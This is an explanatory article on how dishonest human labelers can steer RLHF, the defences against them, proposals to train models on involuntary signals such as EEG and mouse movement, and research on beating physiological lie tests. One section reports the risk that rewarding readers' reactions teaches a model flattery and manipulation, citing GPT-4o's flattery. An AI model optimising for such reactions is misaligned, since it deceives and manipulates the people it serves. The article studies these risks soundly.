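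This is consistent with the Borda result. A labeler who ranks A last to help B is counting on the developer to train the model toward the single highest-scoring answer. If the model only reproduces the labelers' disagreements, there is no single winner for the labeler to change. In practice, developers train the model to favor high-scoring answers far more strongly than the labelers did, so they give up this protection.

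A rule that follows one randomly chosen labeler is called a *random dictatorship*. It belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules that decide each choice separately and use only the direction of people's votes, not their strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one ordinary model can match or closely approach the average effect of a random dictatorship, so a developer would not need to keep a separate model for every labeler. Labelers could still gain by trading votes, and someone with extra accounts would still have more influence.

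Random dictatorship can also produce very bad results for the group, such as when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly wants the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the best possible result has no upper limit. To test the rule on real opinions, they described chatbot responses with 15 features and estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their recorded choices between those responses. They then calculated what each rule would do. In this dataset and three others, on subjects such as kidney allocation, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit because the worst-case pattern of opinion did not occur. These results are calculated from the recorded choices of people who had no reason to expect that lying would help them.

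### Treating false labels as corrupted data

A developer can ignore labelers' motives and assume that some of the data is bad. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and then change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples in any way, including the answers and the labels. Such an attacker could be one person, a coalition or a dishonest supplier.

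Their method first fits a reward model to all the labels. It then sets aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels to which this model assigns the lowest probability, refits the model to the rest, and repeats these steps until the fit barely improves. Finally, it chooses a policy that does well even under the least favorable reward model consistent with the data.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the situations the model could meet. With even coverage, the limit on the loss is almost proportional to the corrupted share of the data, $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions, the limit grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Cutting the corrupted share from 4 percent to 1 percent would therefore reduce the limit by about 75 percent in the best case, 50 percent in the middle case and 29 percent in the worst.

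The method has no fixed breaking point, but its limit on the loss stops being useful once it exceeds the worst loss possible. The developer also has to supply $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee, like Bose and colleagues' certificate, fails if more labels are false than the developer assumed. It could also miss a large change on one narrow subject. Discarding badly fitting examples also helped little in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments.

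### Influence that labelers have to earn

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more weight to labelers with better track records. In each round, labelers state the probability that people will prefer one answer to another. The developer averages these forecasts, using the labelers' current weights, and trains the model on the result. After customers have used the model and shown which answers they prefer, the developer updates each weight:

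$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\,(1-\alpha\times\text{mean squared error}).$$

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, like the logarithm in Miller and colleagues' payments, so a labeler who wants as much weight as possible does best by reporting their real belief. With the recommended step size for five labelers and 100 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.12. A labeler who forecasts 90 percent and is right nine times out of ten has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who always answers "50 percent". After 100 rounds, the first labeler has about seven times as much weight as the second.

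Hao and Duan prove that the combined forecast's total extra error, compared with the best single labeler, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra error per round shrinks towards zero. In principle, this holds even if all but one of the labelers are useless. But the error takes time to shrink, and dishonest labelers start with as much influence as anyone else.

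The proof assumes that labelers want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people who steer a model care about how it ends up behaving. Such a person can earn weight on ordinary questions and use it on the few that matter to them. In the example above, a good labeler who reversed 2 percent of their forecasts would end with only 14 percent less weight than if they had been honest throughout.

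The labelers' motive also explains why Hao and Duan reject the median, which worked well for the five people in the first example. Those five people wanted the result to be close to their own view. Hao and Duan's labelers want the developer to select their own report, so they try to guess where the middle will be and can all settle on an arbitrary number.

The method is also weak because it depends on the customers' verdicts, which have to arrive later, concern the same pairs and come from people who are not trying to steer the model. Hao and Duan tested the method only in simulations, with randomly generated preferences and verdicts.

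### Recovering from a dishonest majority

A small amount of trusted data can make up for a large number of dishonest workers. In Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar's *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), a manager wants to pick out the good items from a large collection. An unknown share $\alpha$ of the workers rate items reliably, and the rest may do anything, including coordinating their lies. The manager can check a few items personally.

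A few trusted checks can identify the reliable workers even when they are a minority. Suppose five groups each make up a fifth of the workforce, and the members of each group agree with one another but not with the other groups. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which group is honest, so the checks are needed.

Let $\beta$ be the share of items that are good, and $\varepsilon$ the share of bad items the manager will tolerate in the final selection. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs

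$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per worker}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon^2}\ \text{checks by the manager}.$$

Neither the number of checks by the manager nor the number of ratings per worker depends on the size of the workforce, and the manager's share of the work does not grow when fewer workers are reliable. If half the items are good and the manager tolerates 10 percent bad ones, the formula gives 200 checks by the manager. It gives 160,000 ratings per worker when half the workers are reliable, and 2.5 million when a fifth are. The formula leaves out constant factors that could change these figures a great deal, so they mainly show how quickly each worker's load grows as reliable workers become scarcer.

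The guarantee also assumes that the manager's judgment determines whether an item is good or bad. If the five groups are communities with different values, the manager's checks will pick out the community that agrees with the manager.

### What happens to honest minorities?

Many of these defences reduce the influence of people who disagree with the rest, and some of those people are honest. If 10 percent of labelers sincerely disagree with the others about a pair of answers and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 10 percent, Mandal and colleagues' method can discard exactly their votes, making the remaining votes unanimous. Hao and Duan's method would likewise reduce the weight of a labeler who reported a minority's needs while most customers wanted something else.

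Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 percent gain 20. Mentioning them raises average utility by 3.2 units per user, but if the only choice is between mentioning them and leaving them out, a majority vote, a median and a Borda count would all leave them out.

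Averaging honestly reported benefits would keep it. But the developer sees only what people report, so it can't tell a student who badly needs the grant from someone who falsely claims to. Any rule that lets a few people's intense need outweigh a majority's preference also rewards people who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the users with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

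They propose recording the disagreement instead of averaging it. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text of the answers could explain 0.53 of the variation in scores, down from 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. A drop like that can alert a developer to a hidden division among labelers.

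The researchers then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model rated the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. The better of their two versions did so 13.4 percent of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But if this method were used on labelers' opinions, a small group could come close to vetoing an answer by pretending to find it terrible.

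Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a minimum benefit for every person or group. The developer maximizes the total benefit as before, but gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the data on chatbot responses, ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and a rule that maximized the total benefit would each have left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. A minimum prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and higher minimums lowered it further. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

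But a labeler can gain extra weight by pretending to be badly off. MaxMin-RLHF's rule of helping whoever is worst off is a special case of setting a minimum, and the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that a labeler can exploit it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that their voting rules are strategyproof, but they don't prove this for the minimums. A developer might set minimums for groups whose needs it can verify without relying on their labels, such as students who qualify for a grant.

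Random dictatorship treats minorities better than a majority vote does, and it doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity. If 20 percent of the labelers want the chatbot to mention Pell Grants, it mentions them 20 percent of the time. A steerer also gets only one person's share of influence. The drawback is that students in the same situation get different answers, and most of those who need the grant get an answer that doesn't mention it.

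Some conflicts disappear if people do not have to share a model, because feedback that changes only your own chatbot cannot steer anyone else's. Halpern and colleagues review methods that adapt a common model to each user from a few of that user's choices. They also report concerns that such models could reinforce what people already believe. Personal models also do not settle how to set rules that must be the same for everyone, such as when to refuse a dangerous request.

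Developers could also collect more information about the disagreement. If each labeler compares only one pair, a 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of labelers and how common each kind is. That would reveal a bloc but not its motives. They also mention that the time a labeler takes to choose can indicate how strong a preference is, without the labeler reporting it. A labeler who knew about the timer could distort this signal by answering faster or waiting.

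## Can a model be trained on reactions people do not choose to give?

A developer could record many of a labeler's reactions without asking for them, including how long the labeler takes to choose. An *involuntary signal* is a bodily or behavioral response, such as brain activity, eye movements or sweating, that equipment records without the person deciding to report it. If labelers cannot control these signals, a developer might learn what they really think even when they would rather hide it. Researchers have already trained models on some of these signals, though mostly for other purposes.

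### Richer, or harder to fake?

The best-known advocate is Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology in Germany and co-founder of Zander Labs. Zander introduced the concept of the *passive brain-computer interface*, a device that infers someone's mental state from their brain activity without any effort from them. According to Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, Zander thinks such devices may offer the most concrete way to align AI with human values. These devices detect broad states such as surprise or irritation, not thoughts. In Brandenburg University of Technology's *A cartoon vision became research*, Zander says that researchers cannot tell, for example, whether someone wants to bake a pizza that night.

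By 2021, AI safety researchers were suggesting that brain recordings could supply more and better training data than typed answers, including a richer measure of approval than yes or no. In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways that neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists six groups of ideas, one of which covers using brain-computer interfaces as a reward signal, for instance by recording people's reactions to actions an AI system was considering. The participants worried that the hardware might arrive too late to matter.

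Such proposals could rest on the claim that the signals carry more information than a label, or on the claim that they are harder to fake. The advocates make the first claim. Zander Labs' *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning* lists four advantages over ordinary feedback: evaluators have nothing extra to do, the feedback arrives continuously, it covers the steps that lead to a judgment as well as the judgment itself, and it can combine several mental states. None of these advantages has to do with dishonesty, although the company mentions evaluators' "motivations and biases" among the weaknesses of ordinary feedback.

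A reader's comment below the workshop summary comes closest to the second claim. The reader suggests that a coarse signal of disgust or fear from several people might be more "trustworthy" than feedback from an AI system, but does not compare it with feedback from people who lie.

A reaction can be informative without being hard to control, or the reverse. Mouse movements may reveal a lot about what someone likes, but anyone can move a mouse on purpose. Sweating is harder to control directly, but it gives little information about which of two answers is better.

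### What each signal tracks

| Signal | Recorded with | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential | Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) | Noticing that something has gone wrong |
| Other EEG responses to words | The same electrodes | Surprise at a word, or attention to an emotionally important one |
| EEG rhythms | The same electrodes | Mental effort |
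| Blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS) | Infrared light shone through the forehead | Sustained effort and attention |
| Gaze and pupil size | Camera | Where someone is looking, and how alert they are |
| Mouse movement | Web browser | Which part of a text someone is reading, especially if they have to scroll |
| Facial expression | Camera | Emotion, real or posed |
| Skin conductance | Sensors on the fingers or wrist | Arousal of any kind, through sweat |

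EEG is fast enough to show a reaction to a single word. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, describe an earlier experiment with the sentence "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded." When "white" replaced "yellow", which made the sentence false, readers' EEG showed a dip in voltage about 0.4 seconds after the word, known as the N400. The same dip appeared when "sour" replaced "yellow", which made the sentence nonsense. An N400 therefore indicates that a word did not fit, but not whether it made the sentence false or nonsensical.

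Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) is slower than EEG because blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond, but it tolerates movement better and suits states that last for a while. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues note in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) that some methods based on faces or gestures require people to adjust their expressions consciously, which makes these methods closer to deliberate reports.

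Signals can also be combined. *Physiological feedback for predictive models*, a Microsoft patent application by Wang, Djuric and colleagues, proposes using gaze to identify which of a model's predictions a user is looking at, and EEG or pupil size to judge whether the user thinks that prediction is wrong.

### From a brain response to a reward

A *decoder* is a statistical model that turns a recorded signal into a guess about what the person perceived or preferred. Researchers first fit it to a person or group using examples whose correct reading they assume they know, a stage called *calibration*. For error-related potentials this is fairly easy, because the researchers can make a robot blunder at a known moment and record what observers' brains do next. The decoder then estimates the probability $p$ that an observer has just perceived an error, and a formula converts $p$ into a reward.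 Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5-p),$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards success and penalizes collisions, and $\alpha$ sets how much the brain signal counts. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a movement that the decoder thinks 80 percent likely to look wrong loses 0.09. One that it thinks 10 percent likely to look wrong gains 0.12.

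Zander's group demonstrated the principle with a cursor that jumped around a grid while people watched. A decoder detected their reaction to each jump, and the program became more likely to move the cursor in directions they seemed to approve of. According to Zander Labs, this cut the average number of moves needed to reach the target from 27 to 13, compared with 10 for a perfect route. In *Harnessing the power of the human brain*, the company adds that participants guided the cursor without conscious effort or even awareness.

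Two studies from Korea University used error-related potentials, a brain signal, to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. The first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), compared three kinds of reward. Late in training, an arm given only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions never completed the task. Adding the decoded brain signal raised the success rate to 39 percent, and adding a detailed reward designed by engineers instead raised it to 54 percent. The decoders were mostly 70 to 90 percent accurate. The researchers call the two success rates comparable, but the 15-point gap is not small, and success varied widely between runs.

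In the second study, which used longer training, the results depended heavily on $\alpha$. The arm succeeded 22 percent of the time without the brain signal. Success peaked at 37 percent when $\alpha$ was 0.3 and fell to 14 percent when it was 0.5. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, and the researchers think the noisy signal had made it too cautious to finish the task. A developer who used such signals would therefore have to limit the weight given to them, even if every observer were honest.

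Both studies replayed recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot; nobody watched the simulated arms. In the second study, the researchers say they fed the recordings to the decoder in order, but not how they matched them to the simulated arm's good and bad movements. The results suggest that a noisy error signal can speed up training, but they are weaker evidence that live observers could provide one.

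### Decoders that have to meet new people

Santaniello and colleagues recruited 25 people to watch or control a robot arm and two simple video games while an fNIRS headband recorded blood flow at the front of the brain. The researchers sometimes made the program perform badly and trained decoders to recognize this from the recordings. The decoders' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67 percent for distinguishing good performance from poor, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With three levels of performance, the average was 46 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

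Those decoders had already seen other data from the same people. When tested on someone new, they averaged about 49 and 29 percent over the six combinations of task and role, no better than guessing. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training raised the averages to about 55 and 41 percent. So a developer with thousands of labelers would have to calibrate a decoder for each one, and would still get a weak signal. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used their decoders to train anything.

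Participants described watching the two games as "boring", and the researchers suspect this boredom lowered the decoders' performance. Labelers who read hundreds of chatbot answers a week would presumably be bored too.

### Can a decoder tell what a reader thinks?

Training on involuntary reactions has produced much weaker results for matters of tone, tact and opinion, which preference labels concern, than for obvious mistakes such as a robot arm dropping a block.

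In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) made the first attempt to train a language model on EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from movie reviews. Their decoder received the text of two sentences together with the readers' brain activity and had to pick the more positive sentence. It was right 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent when given the text alone and 75.4 percent when given the text and random noise. The brain recordings added 3.6 points to the decoder's accuracy with text alone. The gain looks about twice as large in the comparison with noise because the noise lowered the decoder's accuracy.

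Harada and Oseki then used DPO to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to write more positive reviews. On the same 506 pairs, training on the decoder's choices worked about as well as, or slightly better than, training on human ratings or the text-only decoder's choices. But the experiment defined the correct answer as the sentiment the dataset assigned to each sentence, not the reader's preference. If a reader loved a scathing review and the decoder detected this, it counted as a mistake. A dishonest reader would have little influence on a decoder that relies so heavily on the text, but neither would an honest reader with unusual tastes.

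Gherman and Zander tested more directly whether EEG reveals a reader's judgment. They used questionnaires to select students with similar views on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, and analyzed data from 13 of them. The students watched short news videos and then read 160 statements one word at a time. Each statement's moral position became clear only at the last word, and the students then pressed a button to agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. In a second task, the students judged 160 simple factual statements, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy."

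| What the decoder had to tell apart | Average accuracy in calibration |
|---|---|
| Morally charged words and neutral words | 78% |
| False statements and true ones | 66% |
| Statements the reader disagreed with and ones they agreed with | About chance |

Agreement is the reaction that matters for steering. A decoder that detects moral importance can show that an answer touched on something the reader cares about, but not which side the reader took. A labeler who finds an answer offensive would look the same as one who finds it admirable. The decoder may also have learned less about morality than the 78 percent suggests, because the neutral words, such as "should" and "about", came from the middle of sentences, while the charged words came at the end, after a pause, and carried the meaning of the whole statement. Gherman and Zander acknowledge these differences and also report that accuracy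 on factual errors dropped when they tested the decoders on data held back from calibration.

*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, examined conversation rather than reading. It calibrated decoders on simple tasks and then applied them while four people talked with an AI system. Two people did mental arithmetic to calibrate a decoder for mental effort, which reached accuracies of 68 and 81 percent. Its readings tended to rise as they attempted harder words in a spelling contest, but the trend was statistically clear for only one of them.

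The other two people calibrated a decoder for agreement by watching a cursor jump around a grid and mentally judging whether each jump was acceptable. The decoder reached 67 and 64 percent accuracy. During conversation, its output fluctuated constantly instead of responding to particular words, so the researchers did not evaluate it statistically. Agreement in the grid task also meant only that a cursor was heading for a target, which is very different from agreeing with an opinion about abortion.

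The study closest to actual preference labeling is *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026), in which 21 people compared pairs of answers from AI systems that handle both images and text while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings contained some information about people's choices. Adding them to existing reward models worked better than adding noise, but not better than using the reward models alone.

### What mice and eyes give away

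Ordinary users will not wear electrodes, but companies can already record how they move a mouse. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a website where people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk asked chatbots about topics they wanted to learn. The site recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The final dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 people.

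People tended to read further into replies they liked and spend longer on them. Mouse movements followed gaze closely on long replies, because people had to scroll, but only loosely on short ones. The researchers trained a decoder to predict which of two replies a person would say they preferred. A text-only reward model was right about 55 percent of the time on these pairs, since the replies came from good chatbots and rarely differed much. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 percent. Mouse data without gaze gave 63 percent, and gaze without mouse data gave 61 percent.

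The researchers then trained eight small language models on the decoders' predictions, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the models' answers on a ten-point scale. The average grade rose by 0.12 with predictions from text alone, by 0.35 with predictions that used mouse data but not gaze, and by 0.19 with predictions that used both. In a small check on 30 prompts, human raters also graded one model's answers higher after training with mouse and gaze data than before.

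Training on the workers' own stated choices improved the grade by only 0.11. This is odd, because the decoder was meant to predict those choices and got more than a third of them wrong. Chang and colleagues suggest that the decoder helped because it gave a confidence level for each prediction, which let them use a training method that gives more weight to confident predictions. Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1-mini's preferences differ from the workers'. Either way, the higher grade does not show that mouse data is a better guide to what people want than asking them.

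The decoder also learned from those stated choices, so a worker who lied about their preferences during calibration would have trained it to misread reactions. The same problem arises wherever the correct reading of a signal is a matter of opinion, because there is no clear error, such as a robot's blunder, to calibrate against.

### How many readings make a verdict?

Decoders that are right 66 percent of the time might still be useful if a developer could combine many readings. Suppose the readings are independent and the developer takes the majority verdict of 15. The chance that at least eight are right is

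$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.66^k\,0.34^{15-k}\approx 0.90.$$

Fifteen is the smallest odd number that reaches 90 percent. At fifteen readings per question, reading all 160 factual statements in Gherman and Zander's experiment would be enough to settle only about ten questions. Each reader also wore 64 electrodes, so it would be far cheaper to have fifteen people click a button.

Fifteen readings from one person would not reach 90 percent, because the errors are not independent. Averaging removes errors from passing noise, such as a blink, but not errors that recur whenever the same person reads the same kind of sentence. Gherman and Zander, for example, found no N400 in response to false statements, and suggest this was because none of their participants was a native English speaker. Repeating the test would not remove a cause like that, and a false statement also stops being surprising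 after a few readings.

Suppose a decoder is right 90 percent of the time on 60 percent of the statements and 30 percent of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 66 percent. With 15 readings of each statement, the majority answer is almost always right for the first group but right only 5 percent of the time for the second. Overall accuracy is then 62 percent, slightly worse than with a single reading, because taking the majority makes errors more likely on statements the decoder usually gets wrong.

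Counting readings can overstate how much information they contain. Santaniello and colleagues divided their recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds that started one or two seconds apart. Neighboring windows share most of their data, so 15 of them contain far less information than 15 separate recordings.

Combining readings from 15 people reduces errors specific to each person. It doesn't correct errors the decoder makes for everyone, such as treating moral importance as disapproval. If one person deliberately produces a false reaction, more readings from that person only give that reaction more weight.

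### What a model learns from being rewarded for reactions

An error-related potential shows that someone perceived an error, whether or not there was one. Suppose a model's reward is $1-p$, as in the first robot study. A factual mistake that the reader notices might have a $p$ of 0.8 and earn 0.2. Correcting the mistake might lower $p$ to 0.1 and earn 0.9, but so would rewording it so that the reader no longer notices. A true statement that contradicts what the reader believes might have a $p$ of 0.6 and earn 0.4. Training on this reward would favor smooth, unsurprising text, true or not.

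Ordinary ratings have a similar weakness, as the flattery in GPT-4o showed. Brain responses could make it worse, because they occur within a second, before the reader has time to reconsider. A person who enjoys flattery can still vote against it, but a decoder would record only the enjoyment. A model trained on millions of such reactions might become very good at producing them, and some AI safety researchers worry that this amounts to teaching it to manipulate people. The danger is greater when the reactions serve as the reward than when the model only uses them as information. Zander also worries that social networks could exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate their users, and doubts that regulation alone would prevent it.

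Regulation may also limit the use of these signals on paid labelers. Gherman and Zander say it is unclear how to comply with a clause of the EU's AI Act that restricts inferring people's emotions at work. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Nobody tried to fool the decoder

None of these researchers report asking participants to mislead a decoder, and no participant had an outside stake in a trained model's behavior. The robot studies and Harada and Oseki's experiment reused old recordings, so the people recorded could not have known their reactions would train anything. The four people in the dialogue study followed instructions.

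Data cleaning also removed some of the cases that would matter most. Gherman and Zander discarded statements when a reader was uncertain or contradicted the expected answer, an average of about 17 of the 160 moral statements and 9 of the 160 factual ones. This makes sense for calibration, but it excludes cases where a person's report disagreed with the assumed truth. Chang and colleagues removed 24 of their original 83 workers, mainly for weak or noncommittal summaries of what they had read. Those workers were probably careless, whereas someone determined to steer the model would read everything, write a good summary and stay in the dataset.

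The reported accuracies therefore come from people who cooperated, or at least had no reason to resist. They don't measure how far accuracy would fall if someone deliberately thought about something else, scrolled slowly through a reply they disliked, or judged the cursor's jumps against a different target. Lie-detection researchers have tested people who try to defeat physiological measurements, but with different equipment and questions.

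## How well can people defeat physiological measurement?

Suspects who take a lie detector test have an obvious reason to try to defeat it, so lie detection researchers have studied deliberate resistance for decades. A *countermeasure* is anything a person does deliberately to change a physiological measurement. After brief training, people have weakened most of the signals researchers have tested, though a few are much harder to weaken than the rest.

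### Two kinds of test

Police examiners in the United States mostly use the *comparison-question test*. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and circulation while the examiner asks about the crime and, for comparison, about other matters, such as whether the person has ever betrayed a friend. Someone who reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime will probably fail. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) explains that most researchers reject this method because no bodily response is unique to lying, and an honest suspect may react to an accusation as strongly as a lying one.

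A *concealed information test* is used to detect knowledge instead of lies, by checking whether a person's body responds more strongly to one critical item than to similar neutral ones. If a thief took a ring, the examiner might ask a suspect whether the stolen object was a watch, a necklace, a ring, a bracelet or an earring. People react to things that mean something to them with an *orienting response*, in which they sweat slightly more, their heart slows, their breathing becomes shallower and their pupils widen. Only someone who knows the ring was stolen has a reason to react more to it than to the other objects.

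This design protects innocent people well, provided the details of the crime stay secret. With five items per question, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the critical one. If the examiner asks six questions and fails anyone who reacts most strongly to the critical item on at least four, about 1.7 percent of innocent people will fail by chance.

Researchers often report accuracy as the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the critical item reacts to it more distinctly than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of laboratory studies in which skin conductance separated the two groups by 1.55 standard deviations (an AUC of about 0.86),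 breathing by 1.11 (about 0.78) and heart rate by 0.89 (about 0.74).

### Why adding works better than hiding

Both tests compare one response with others, so a person can try to shrink the response that would give them away or enlarge the others. Ben-Shakhar reports that countermeasures to the concealed information test work best when people enlarge their responses to neutral items.

Raising responses to neutral items can lower a person's score because the scoring depends on how the responses rank. In a system devised by the psychologist David Lykken, a set of items scores 2 if the critical item draws the largest response, 1 if it draws the second largest, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the critical item produces a response of 10 and each of four neutral items a response of 5. A person who cuts the critical response by a fifth still scores 2, but one who raises two of the neutral responses to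 12 scores 0, even with the same response to the critical item.

Enlarging a response is also easier to control than suppressing one, because almost anyone can do or think of something that makes them sweat more, but few people can sweat less at will. Trying to suppress a reaction also draws the person's attention to the item they want to ignore. In one early study that Elaad and Zvi review, countermeasures aimed at the critical items made those items easier to detect from skin responses.

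Wanting to pass the test does not help by itself either. Ben-Shakhar cites a meta-analysis in which skin conductance separated people with and without the knowledge by 1.89 standard deviations when experimenters gave them an incentive or instruction to avoid detection, and by 1.45 otherwise. People who try hard without a method seem to find the critical items even more significant.

### Bodies, thoughts and drugs

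*Physical* countermeasures use muscle tension, controlled breathing or mild pain to produce a response at a chosen moment. *Mental* ones use emotional memories, demanding mental tasks or shifts of attention. *Pharmacological* ones use drugs or alcohol to dampen responses throughout the test.

Honts, Raskin and Kircher published the best-known experiment on the comparison-question test in 1994. They recruited 120 people from the general community and assigned 100 of them to commit a staged crime. They trained 80 of the guilty people to use either a physical or a mental countermeasure during the comparison questions. Both kinds worked equally well, and about half of the trained people beat the test. The researchers also found the countermeasures hard to detect, either with instruments or by watching.

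The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists advising the US government, estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. It concluded that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", but limited this conclusion to people untrained in countermeasures. The committee noted that people can deliberately alter every signal a polygraph records, but it did not know whether they could do so well enough to fool an examiner trained to look for signs of countermeasures. It worried most about serious security threats such as spies, who have a strong motive and the resources to prepare.

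Drugs have a weaker record. According to the National Research Council, a small study of students in 1981 found that the tranquilizer meprobamate made concealed knowledge harder to detect. A larger comparison in 1992 used the same dose and found no effect from meprobamate, diazepam or the beta-blocker propranolol. Another experiment found no effect from diazepam or a stimulant. Studies of people who were drunk during the staged crime have had mixed results, and alcohol may work by weakening the memory instead of the response to it. A drug that dampens every response equally still leaves the response to the critical item the largest, which may explain the weak results. The council nevertheless thought it too early to rule out drug effects, because researchers had tested few drugs and had not varied the doses.

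### Skin gives way before breath

Two studies published in 1996, one by Ben-Shakhar and Dolev and the other by Honts and colleagues, tested mental countermeasures against the concealed information test. According to Ben-Shakhar, both found that the countermeasures made knowledge significantly harder to detect from skin conductance but did not affect detection from breathing. Honts and colleagues had people manipulate their responses to two chosen neutral items, and physical countermeasures generally worked better than mental ones.

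Elaad and Zvi describe a later study in which physical countermeasures weakened detection from skin responses but mental ones did not. They also cite recent work in which countermeasures affected eye measures, such as blinking and how long people looked at an item, more than skin, heart or breathing measures. Countermeasures reduced the difference in reactions, but in all the studies Elaad and Zvi review, people who knew the critical items still reacted to them more than people who didn't.

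The number of questions probably matters too. In 1960 Lykken tested whether people could fake their skin responses well enough to pass. He questioned 20 people on 25 biographical details each and identified all of them. To beat a test that long, a person has to keep producing false responses at the right moments. In the meta-analysis that Ben-Shakhar cites, tests with at least six questions separated people by 1.99 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 for shorter ones.

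Breathing resisted countermeasures best, which is odd because it is the signal people control most easily. But the mental methods in these studies were meant to cause arousal, which shows up mainly in sweat. Someone who deliberately altered their breathing might do much better, and the National Research Council lists breath control among the known physical countermeasures.

Breathing is also a weaker signal than skin conductance or heart rate. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports results from 38 people whom the Japanese police had tested and later confirmed to have known the critical details. On a single question, skin conductance revealed the knowledge 52.5 percent of the time, heart rate 49.5 percent, breathing 38.1 percent and pulse volume 26.2 percent. Examiners combine several questions and measures, so their overall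 detection rate should be higher. But an examiner who relied on breathing to defeat countermeasures would miss more of the people who used none.

Some people may not need a countermeasure. Matsuda and colleagues cite a study in which about one person in four showed no skin response to the kind of stimulus that normally causes one.

### The P300 and the test built to protect it

The P300 is a rise in brain voltage that begins about 0.3 seconds or more after someone notices something rare and meaningful. Because EEG recordings are noisy, a test usually needs several hundred stimulus presentations to measure it. *The effect of mental countermeasures* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites an average AUC of 0.88 for concealed information tests that use the P300.

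People can learn to manipulate even a response that appears in under a second. In 2004, Rosenfeld, Soskins, Bosh and Ryan taught people to make small hidden responses to some of the neutral items, which made those items meaningful to them. With several critical details in each run, the test detected 82 percent of the guilty people who used no countermeasure and 18 percent of those who did. A second experiment used one critical detail and tested the same people in three successive weeks. The test detected 92 percent of them in the first week and 50 percent in the second, when they used the countermeasure. In the third week they stopped using it, but the detection rate rose only to 58 percent, possibly because the neutral items still meant something to them. Each group had only about a dozen people.

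A neutral item that has a private meaning for the person also produces a P300, so the critical item stands out less. The critical item also competes for attention with the other tasks in the test, which makes its P300 smaller. People in these experiments therefore did not have to hide recognition of anything.

Rosenfeld's laboratory responded in 2008 with the *complex trial protocol*. In the older test, people had to recognize an item while deciding which button to press. In the new version, they first press a button to show that they have seen the item, and only then respond to a second, unrelated stimulus. The critical item produces a larger P300 because less is competing for attention. In the first study, the protocol detected more than 90 percent of people with concealed knowledge, even when they used countermeasures.

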